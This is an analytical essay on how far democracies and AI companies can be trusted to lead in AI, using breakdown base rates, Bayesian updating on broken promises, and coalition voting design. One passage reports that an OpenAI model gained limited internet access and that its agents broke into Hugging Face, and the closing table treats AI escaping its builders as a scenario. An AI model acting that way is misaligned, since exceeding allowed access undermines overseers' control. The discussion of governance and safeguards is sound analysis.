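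*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) compares how many democratic breakdowns four databases recorded between 2000 and 2018: 22 each in Polity and Freedom House, 31 in the Lexical Index and 40 in V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy). The world had roughly 95 democracies in a typical year, so about 1% to 2% broke down each year. Many of these breakdowns didn't last. Treisman counts only 15 V-Dem democracies that became autocracies between 2000 and 2020, so most of the 40 must have been temporary or must have occurred in countries that had only just become democratic.

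Autocracies seem to fall more often. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, list 280 autocratic regimes in 110 countries between 1946 and 2010. At most one regime per country can have survived to the end, so at least 170 fell. If all 110 countries had been autocracies for all 65 years, 170 falls would mean a rate of 2.4% a year. The real rate must be higher, because many were democracies for part of the time.

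But one autocracy can replace another. Treisman counts 19 V-Dem autocracies that became democracies between 2000 and 2020, or about 1% of autocracies a year. That lower rate, not the rate at which autocratic regimes fall, is the relevant one for judging whether a China with the most powerful AI would liberalise.

Political regimes are much shorter-lived under a broader definition. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* defines a regime as the formal and informal rules for selecting leaders, and finds more than 2,000 of them in 197 states and territories from 1789 to 2016. The average regime therefore lasted less than 23 years. Many of the changes from one regime to the next were smaller than the end of a democracy, but even a small change in who chooses the leader could matter a great deal if that leader controls the most capable AI.

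### Rich and old democracies

Richer democracies are less likely to break down. In Treisman's models, a democracy with twice the income per person has a yearly risk of breakdown that is a fifth to a third lower, depending on the database. Older democracies are also less likely to break down. Nearly three quarters of the breakdowns in the Polity data happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 per person. Apart from foreign occupations, Treisman finds no democracy that failed with an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years of democracy. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers breakdowns from 1920 to 2019, also concludes that affluent democracies are very likely to endure.

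The United States had an income of about $55,000 a head in 2018 and is one of the oldest democracies. Treisman estimated its yearly risk of democratic breakdown at 0.04% using Polity, 0.07% using V-Dem and 0.6% using Freedom House. Over 50 years, these figures give total risks of 2%, 3% and 26%, so the choice of database makes a large difference.

A lack of past failures also can't rule out a moderate risk. The Skeptonomics blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* pools 1,076 years of experience from democracies more than 50 years old and finds no backsliding. If the true yearly risk were 0.28%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, and that risk would add up to 13% over 50 years. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the years come from a small number of countries that mostly lived through the same long peace. The record also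 depends on where the count begins and whose definitions it uses. In the Polity data, for example, Greek democracy failed in 1915 after 52 years.

### Six great powers since 1900

Most countries in these databases will never lead in AI. The great powers are most like a future leader, but there are very few of them. The table lists one reasonable set of breaks in their political systems, along with some large changes in values that happened without a break.

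| Country | Breaks in the political system | Large changes without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1918–19, republic; 1933, Nazi dictatorship; 1945–49, occupation and two new states | None counted |
| Japan | 1932, end of party governments; 1945–47, occupation and new constitution | None counted |
| Russia | 1917, two revolutions; 1991, end of the Soviet Union; after 2000, gradual return to autocracy | 1956, rejection of Stalin's terror |
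| China | 1912, end of the empire; 1928, Nationalist government; 1949, Communist government | 1978, market reforms |
| Britain | None | From 1947, end of the empire |
| United States | None | 1964–65, civil rights laws |

The table has 11 breaks in 756 country-years, or about 1.5% a year. Adding the four changes in the last column raises the rate to 2%. At that rate, a system and its main values have a 37% chance of lasting 50 years. Also counting women's suffrage, which came to both Britain and the United States after 1900, would raise the rate further.

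Britain and the United States have gone a combined 252 years without a break. But even if each country's risk of a break were 1.2% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. At that risk, each country would have a 45% chance of a break over the next 50 years. The 11 breaks are also not independent evidence. The First World War helped destroy the German and Russian monarchies, and democracy collapsed in Germany a year after party government ended in Japan.

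At least four of the breaks came during or after defeat in a world war. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have to fear defeat, and excluding those four breaks lowers the rate to about 0.9%. The remaining breaks include the Nazi takeover and the end of the Soviet Union, neither of which was imposed by a foreign army.

The American case also shows why a surviving constitution is a poor measure of surviving values. In 1925, southern states enforced racial segregation and kept most Black citizens from voting. If the government of that time had been able to lock in its values, the constitution would still be in force today, but the civil rights laws might never have passed. In the formula, reform lowers s, because the institutions that people trusted at the start no longer govern, but it may raise u, the value of the future once those institutions have changed. Someone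 who wants a country to lead because it corrects its mistakes is making a claim about u.

### The United States and China now

V-Dem's scores come from surveys of more than 4,200 experts. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States 0.79 for 2023, 0.75 for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025. The United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in a year and lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. China is among the lowest-scoring countries, along with North Korea and Myanmar.

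The American score fell mostly because Congress did less to check the president. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over a century, while the measure for courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Election scores didn't change, because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years and its experts considered the 2024 elections free and fair.

Nord and colleagues call the speed of this decline unprecedented in modern history. Viktor Orbán took about four years to lower Hungary's score by as much, and Narendra Modi took about a decade in India. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators object that its language is inflated and that it neglects uncertainty. They point out that 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change in 2025, but they confirm the American fall, which they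 call "the big story". Their criticism therefore applies more to claims about a worldwide collapse of democracy than to those about the United States.

Expert ratings have deeper problems. Treisman rejected V-Dem's measure of political polarisation partly because it rated the United States in 2020 as more polarised than Germany in 1932 or Rwanda in 1994. Experts who know that a democracy later collapsed may also remember its earlier years as worse than they were. Many of those rating the United States may be alarmed by the same news. Still, they are judging concrete events, such as the dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies, so bias alone probably can't explain such a large fall in its rating.

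The United States' loss of V-Dem's liberal democracy status is also some evidence against the view that wealth and age protect a democracy. In Treisman's data, no country had lost that status with an income above $25,000 a head or after more than 44 years as a liberal democracy. The United States was more than twice as rich and had been a liberal democracy for longer. It still counts as a democracy by V-Dem's looser standard, so wealth and age may still prevent a complete breakdown. But the independent courts and legislature that many supporters of an American lead have in mind are part of the stricter standard.

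Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January. Boix and colleagues treat an opposition victory that removes a government as a strong sign, though not proof, of free and fair elections. The midterm result is weaker evidence because Congress doesn't choose the president, but it shows that the president's opponents can still win national elections. Control of Congress will let Democrats hold hearings and issue subpoenas, so the measure that fell furthest could now recover. The president keeps his veto and his command of the executive branch, and whether he or his party would give up the presidency will be tested in 2028.

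According to Nord and colleagues, countries reversed about 70% of the democratic declines in the current worldwide wave, most often around the end of the first electoral cycle. But recovery can be slow and incomplete. The American democracy score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term and had recovered only to 0.79 by 2023. Poland voted out its government in 2023 but still scores below its 2015 level. If people make lasting decisions about AI while a democracy is in decline, a recovery ten years later may come too late to undo them.

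### Whether the past is still a guide

The causes of political survival have changed before. Boix and colleagues found that income, literacy and other signs of economic development were very good predictors of which countries were democracies before the First World War, but much weaker predictors afterwards. By the mid-1970s, a country's location predicted democracy better than its economy did. Being a democracy in 1900 correlated at 0.62 with being one in 1950 and at 0.55 with being one in 1975. There was therefore considerable continuity through two world wars, but also considerable change, even without advanced AI.

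AI could make democracies less stable by weakening the link between wealth and freedom. Treisman suggests that rich countries stay democratic partly because educated, well-connected citizens are hard to control. Oil wealth may work differently, since a ruler with oil revenue needs less tax from the public and can pay for repression. *Why Democracies Survive* limits its reassuring conclusion to countries whose wealth comes from industry, not from resources like oil. If AI systems did most of the work, the government that controlled them might be in the position of an oil state, however rich its citizens were. But the evidence on oil is mixed, since its effect is statistically significant in only one of Treisman's four databases.

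AI could also help democracies. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe an experiment in which a language model suggested more polite wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and the conversations improved. In another experiment, members of a group preferred a model's statements of their shared opinion to statements written by people. But Summerfield and colleagues also warn that AI could make surveillance easier and shift power and wealth away from ordinary citizens. Better conversations would do little to stop a president who no longer needed human soldiers or officials.

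AI might stabilize autocracies more than democracies, because many autocracies fall when soldiers, officials or crowds stop obeying. Suppose AI raises s to 0.9 for B, the one-party state, and lowers it to 0.3 for A, the democracy. If the other inputs stay the same, A's advantage over B grows from 0.08 to 0.096, because B's worse institutions last longer. This assumes that a fallen democracy is worth 0.5. If it is worth only 0.3, A's lead is worth 0.31 and B's is worth 0.33, so B becomes the better leader.

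It is also unclear whether political risk should be measured per calendar year. If AI brings a century of technological progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could, it may also bring a century of political upheaval. If a political system has a 1% risk of ending per year of ordinary history, it would then have a 37% chance of surviving that decade, compared with 90% if only calendar time matters. But rapid growth has tended to protect democracies. In Treisman's Polity model, each extra percentage point of growth is associated with a risk about 8% lower. At that rate, growth of 30% a year would remove more than 90% of the risk, but no country has ever sustained such growth, so the model can't reliably predict its effect.

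With so much uncertainty, a single number for s would be misleading. For decisions made about 20 years from now, yearly risks between 0.5% and 4% give an s between 0.45 and 0.9. The lower value of s allows for the present decline in the United States and for some speeding up of political change. A sudden AI-assisted seizure of power would be a further risk, and no database contains a case of one.

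### A coalition as a hedge

Having several democracies share control of advanced AI may be safer than relying on one. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill says that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, but that even with only five democracies, it is unlikely that all of them would.

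Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's tentative design for such a coalition. The coalition would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would build AGI together and agree not to train rival frontier systems. Votes would be based on ownership. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obey the project's rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%.

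Suppose each founder has an independent 10% chance of turning authoritarian before the lasting decisions. Over 20 years, that is a yearly risk of about 0.5%. The chance that at least five of the nine do so is

Σ C(9,k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9

which is about 0.09%. If the nine countries had one vote each, the coalition would be more than a hundred times safer than a single democracy.

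But the United States alone holds a majority of the votes, which is all that ordinary decisions need. If it turned authoritarian, it could make all of these decisions even if the other eight countries stayed democratic, so the risk of authoritarian control over ordinary decisions stays at 10%. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he doubts that it would join otherwise.

Major decisions, including the AI's basic goals, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, have more protection. They need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block a change that made the AI loyal to an American president. However, the draft treaty at the end of the proposal requires only two thirds of the votes, not the founders' agreement. Companies can buy shares but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted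 only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, which is enough to make even major decisions alone.

The nine risks are also probably not independent. Nord and colleagues list both Britain and the United States as declining democracies in 2025, and listed South Korea a year earlier. Wars, economic crises and new technology can hit many countries at once, as they did in the 1930s. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a worldwide shock that gives each of the nine countries a 55% chance of turning authoritarian, and that without the shock each has a 5% chance. Each country's overall risk is still 10%, but the chance that a majority turn authoritarian is about 6.2%, compared with 0.09% if the risks were independent. Advanced AI could be this kind of shock, since all nine countries would get it together.

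Membership might also reduce each country's own risk. MacAskill argues that the founders would all want the AI's rules to forbid helping any leader stage a coup, including a coup in the United States. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so a group of them is less likely to write dangerous rules than a single leader who wants to become one. This benefit would remain even if the countries' risks were closely linked, as long as the founders wrote the rules before the shock and the AI followed them.

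A government that turned authoritarian might break the treaty. MacAskill proposes that, if technically feasible, every founder should have a switch to shut down the project's data centres, and the encrypted weights should be divided among the founders so that two thirds of them had to agree before anyone could use the model. But half of the computing power would be on American soil, and a running system normally has to decrypt its weights, so soldiers who seized a working data centre might be able to copy them. The other founders could refuse to supply chips or chipmaking machines, but Japan, South Korea and Germany depend on American troops for their defence, which would make it harder for them to refuse if the United States were the government that broke the treaty.

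## What the record of AI companies says about trusting them

Unless a government takes over the laboratory that builds the most capable AI, the people who run that laboratory may decide what the AI does. Donors, investors and engineers often back one company because they trust its leaders more than those of its rivals. Nobody can estimate a yearly failure rate for AI companies as they can for democracies, because democracies have a record of two centuries and DeepMind, the oldest of the leading laboratories, dates only from 2010. But the companies have made many public promises, and some became expensive to keep.

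### What a broken promise shows

Suppose someone is 60% confident that a company is trustworthy, meaning that it would give up a good deal of profit to keep its word. Then, with rivals close behind, the company drops a promise to pause dangerous work. A trustworthy company might do this 50% of the time, since pausing alone could hand the lead to somebody worse, while an untrustworthy one might do it 80% of the time. The *likelihood ratio* is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, meaning that an untrustworthy company is 1.6 times as likely to break the promise as a trustworthy one.

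To update, divide the odds that the company is trustworthy by this ratio. The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and fall to about 0.94, which is a probability of 48%. The same method gives the other results here:

| What the company does | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if untrustworthy | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a costly promise | 50% | 80% | 48% |
| Keeps a costly promise | 50% | 20% | 79% |
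| Breaks a cheap promise | 5% | 40% | 16% |
| Keeps a cheap promise | 95% | 60% | 70% |

The percentages are invented, but in general, breaking a promise that was easy to keep is much stronger evidence that a company can't be trusted than breaking one under heavy pressure.

Pressure excuses the company for breaking a promise, but it doesn't make the company's next promise any more reliable. In this example, the chance that the company keeps its next promise that is hard to keep was 38% before it broke the first one and is 35% afterwards. An observer's opinion of the company needn't change much, because the company was already unlikely to keep such a promise. This matters for the long run because the pressure will probably be greatest when AI is most powerful.

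Several broken promises may also have a single cause. A company that needs money, for example, might change its ownership, hurry its releases and shrink its safety team. Three broken promises with a ratio of 1.6 each would lower confidence to 27% if they were independent, but that figure would be too low if they shared a cause.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would work for humanity as a whole, without needing to make money. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added that it would stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project had similar values and came close to building AGI first.

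In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit, which kept control. Any laboratory that wanted to stay at the frontier needed that kind of money, so the change is weak evidence of bad faith, but it shows that OpenAI's leaders would rather accept investors than fall behind.

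On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety, so it is poor evidence about how OpenAI handles dangerous systems. But the board had the legal power to choose who ran the company and could not enforce its decision against the opposition of the staff and Microsoft.

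A less famous promise may be better evidence, because OpenAI set the amount itself and needed nobody else's cooperation to deliver it. In July 2023 the company said it would give a team working on the control of superintelligence 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that the team had never received that share. Competition for computing power is some excuse, but a weaker one than the need for investment was in 2019.

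OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that its non-profit give up control of the business, then dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it restructured the business as a *public benefit corporation*, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose, with a board appointed by the non-profit. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and left the non-profit with about 26% of the company and Microsoft with about 27%. The non-profit formally kept control, but this may be better evidence about the law than about OpenAI, because OpenAI had to satisfy state officials.

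Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, sued over these changes. His lawyer told the jury that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity", according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a non-profit forever and that Musk had wanted sole control, as Scripps News reported. In May 2026 the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) notes that jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. A late claim fails whether or not OpenAI betrayed its mission, so the verdict is almost no evidence either way.

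OpenAI also paused work twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that it was stopping some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. OpenAI risked its lead of a few months over rivals by pausing, which counts in its favour. But its agents had already broken into Hugging Face by then, and an untrustworthy company under that much scrutiny might have paused too.

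### Anthropic

Anthropic began with a disagreement inside OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who led research there, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five colleagues. He has since said that it made more sense to pursue their own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and came to dominate the market. Anthropic had given up a chance to be first, and this kind of restraint, which goes against a company's commercial interest, should raise confidence most, although Anthropic was then a small company with few investors to satisfy.

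Anthropic made its best-known commitment in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

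Anthropic (2026) dropped the commitment in February, in version 3.0 of the policy. It explained that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. For example, a RAND report found that nobody can yet protect a model's weights against the most capable states. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor).

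The pressure was real, but Anthropic had foreseen it. By its own account, it already expected in 2023 that some later safeguards would be beyond any one company, and it hoped governments would be helping by then. It could have promised from the start to pause only if others did, and its failure to state that exception is a reason to trust it less. But it withdrew the pledge openly, before reaching the higher levels where it expected trouble. A deceptive company might have kept the popular wording and interpreted it loosely. Given both points, a ratio somewhere near the 1.6 in the example seems fair.

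The new version replaced the pledge with public safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and with risk reports every three to six months. These terms may change too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists earlier versions from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than five months after it. Relying on the policy to govern a decision in 2030 therefore means trusting whoever is revising it then.

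Anthropic did keep an important part of the old policy. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and it has maintained them since, though they have not always worked. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier. The company showed honesty in disclosing a gap that reflects badly on its competence.

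The same August report raised a harder question about honesty. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI contributed much to research. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more hesitant private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but still thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

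METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to METR, "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It would also have been easy for Anthropic to write, since the word "roughly" reveals no secrets to a competitor. Understating the speed-up in public is therefore closer to breaking a promise that is easy to keep than one that is hard to keep, though the difference between 1.97 and 2 is so small that carelessness might explain it.

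METR could find the discrepancy only because Anthropic gave it the private report and extensive other data. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. A different part of the August report had been reviewed in October under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) notes that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing.

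*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Days earlier, the company had told investors that it might "imminently" do so, and on 10 November it said it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The public correction took about three months. When progress is very fast, a company might train a new model in that time.

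### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's main safeguard against its own commercial interests is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says that the Trust elects a majority of the board. A separate company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote it on those matters, however many shares they buy.

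According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share expires if fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the public's. The Trust has no expiry date, so it would gain influence as founders left. Its chair runs a health charity, and the other three trustees are the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. A fifth seat was empty in October.

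Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and considers the trustees better suited to general good governance than to AI safety. If so, the structure protects Anthropic's mission from outside shareholders much better than from its founders, and, as at OpenAI in 2023, staff who side with the chief executive can defeat the people meant to supervise him. The Trust has never publicly tried to stop the founders from doing something they wanted, so nobody knows whether it could.

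### One promise that many companies made

AI companies are easier to compare when they have made the same promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would each publish a framework for managing severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Meta published one days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, missed the deadline.

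Publishing a document takes little effort, so meeting the deadline is only a slightly good sign, and missing it is a fairly bad one. Chinese law partly excuses Zhipu, because it already requires developers to submit public chatbots for a government security assessment. But that assessment largely covers what a chatbot might tell its users rather than the severe risks that the Seoul promise addressed.

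| Company | Change in mission or ownership | Kept | Dropped, missed or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-profit to public benefit corporation | Non-profit appoints the board | Cap on returns; computing power for control research |
| Anthropic | Private to listed company | Weapons safeguards, with a gap; Trust elects most directors | Pledge to pause training |
| Google DeepMind | Independent company to part of Google | Risk framework | Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons |
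| xAI | Benefit corporation to part of SpaceX | Draft framework | Deadline for the final framework; benefit status |
| Meta | None comparable | Risk framework | Strong preference for releasing weights |
| Zhipu | University spin-off to listed company | Open release of many models | Risk framework by the deadline |

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence, but the talks failed in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles a promise not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Demis Hassabis has led DeepMind throughout, but that didn't keep Google from dropping the promise.

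Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation and dropped that status within about a year. The company later became part of SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta. He argued in 2024 that open release was the safest path for AI, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

Counting the entries in the table would be unfair to companies that promised more. Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause, while Meta never made one. A company that avoids promises that are hard to keep will break few, though it may be no more careful than the others.

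### Whether the differences last

Competition has made the companies more alike in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations, each with a separate body that chooses directors. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone.

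Some of this convergence came from other companies raising their safety standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in letting METR assess the danger from AI agents inside their companies. Because the least careful companies have improved in some respects and the most careful one has given up its most demanding promise, it now matters less which of them leads.

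Investors add to the pressure, even when they can't vote the founders out. Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Employees who own shares can now see every day how much money a delay might cost them.

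Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers may influence its decisions more than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, Anthropic would need about 12 years to pay for this, even if it spent nothing on anything else. It therefore has to keep growing quickly, which it probably can't do without better models. The Trust could replace the directors, but the new directors would still have to meet these commitments.

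The companies also stay different partly because researchers who think their employer is careless can move, and some have. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's disbanded team, left for Anthropic in May 2024 after saying publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. If careful people keep gathering in one company, it may stay careful for a while despite competition. Anthropic's recent six-week delay in training its next model and the access it gave METR are some evidence of this. But people who moved for this reason may also find it hard to believe that their new employer is careless.

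### Backing the most careful laboratory

Amodei argues that refusing to build powerful AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed, so that its rivals compete on safety. A successful company also has more influence over laws. Amodei says that Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He now wants compulsory outside testing and a government that can block dangerous models, as it can ground unsafe aircraft.

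The benefit of helping a careful laboratory lead depends heavily on how much more likely it is than other laboratories to keep control of its AI. Suppose the careful laboratory has an 82% chance of keeping control if it leads, and every other laboratory has an 80% chance. If a large investment raises the careful laboratory's chance of leading from 30% to 35%, the overall chance that people keep control rises by 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 percentage points. The investment does harm if the extra competition hurries every laboratory enough to lower the overall chance by more than that. If the careful laboratory had a 90% chance of keeping control, the gain would be 0.5 points.

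But suppose the investment also led every other laboratory to copy some safeguards, raising their chance from 80% to 81%. One of them still leads 65% of the time, so this adds 0.65 points. The case for backing a careful laboratory therefore depends more on whether its rivals imitate it than on whether it wins. This is why the frameworks of 2023 are important evidence for that case, and why the loss of the pause pledge is worse, since rivals now have no such pledge to copy.

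Critics argue that people worried about AI's dangers created much of the race to build it. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century in 2011. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and they and others founded OpenAI. Distrust within OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. Each group had reasons to think itself more responsible, but also added another competitor to the race.

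The AI race would plausibly have happened without OpenAI and Anthropic. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and companies like Meta and Zhipu entered the field for reasons other than fear of a careless rival. But OpenAI and Anthropic may still have done serious harm if they brought powerful AI forward by a year. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

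Another reply is that nobody can undo these decisions. With several laboratories already at the frontier, helping one of them adds much less competition than founding OpenAI did. That is a good answer for an engineer choosing between existing employers, but it is less convincing for someone providing billions of dollars, because Anthropic is no longer just keeping up with others. Brinsa reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or three wouldn't have surprised them. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that rivals will beat it otherwise.

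The most general defence is that if the careful laboratory stopped, a less careful one would take its place. That argument would apply equally next year and the year after, however dangerous the systems became, so a laboratory that accepts it needs to say in advance what would make it stop anyway. Anthropic's pause pledge and OpenAI's promise to help a safer project that got close to AGI both did that. Anthropic has withdrawn its pledge, and OpenAI has never announced that its condition had been met.

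### Karpf's case against trusting any chief executive

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) responds to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, though he does not believe this of Altman or Musk. He objects that commercial pressure distorts good intentions in predictable ways. For example, Amodei was worried enough to ask the whole industry to slow down, yet he did not postpone selling Anthropic's shares. Karpf also thinks that every step in Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic would revise any step that got in its way.

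Karpf is especially sceptical of Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what company staff earned, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's funders paid them just as well as the staff, they would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before it collapsed. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be a real check.

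METR's November reports, published seven weeks later, partly answer this. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic about its research speed two weeks before the company's shares began trading, when criticism was particularly unwelcome. So evaluators can judge independently. But Anthropic still decided what evidence the public could see, which is the dependence Gyges describes.

Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked in June for compulsory testing and government power to block models, and in September he asked governments to require evaluators at every company. Karpf's narrower claim, that Anthropic supports only rules that give it an advantage, such as making competitors adopt tests it already performs, is harder to answer. He would prefer regulators to use the powers they already have, and cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade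 Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

His argument also applies to chief executives more trustworthy than any current ones. In the example of the broken promise, even a company known to be trustworthy kept its promise under competitive pressure only half the time. A law binding every competitor would remove much of the reason to break the promise, and might raise that figure to 90%. Without the law, replacing an untrustworthy company with a trustworthy one would raise the chance only from 20% to 50%. A donor who could help pass such a law might therefore do more good than one who helped the best laboratory get ahead.

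Such a law would also test Karpf's suspicion that Anthropic only wants rules that hurt its rivals. That suspicion would be much harder to defend if Anthropic still supported a government's power to block models when the model was its own.

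## Arguments that the outcome would be much the same whoever leads

Four arguments suggest that the far future hardly depends on who leads in AI. A senator who votes for the chip ban to keep the United States ahead assumes otherwise, as does a donor who backs the most careful laboratory. Two of the arguments are pessimistic and imply that nobody's values will guide the future. The other two are optimistic and imply that good values will mostly be realized whoever is in charge.

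| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI escapes whoever builds it | No likely leader can control superintelligence, and escaped systems would do much the same things whoever trained them |
| Competition decides | Nobody can end the competition between states, companies and AI systems, and it rewards the same behaviour everywhere for long enough to eliminate the alternatives |
| Reflection leads to the same values | Every likely controller would ask superintelligent AI for moral advice, hear much the same answer and act on it |
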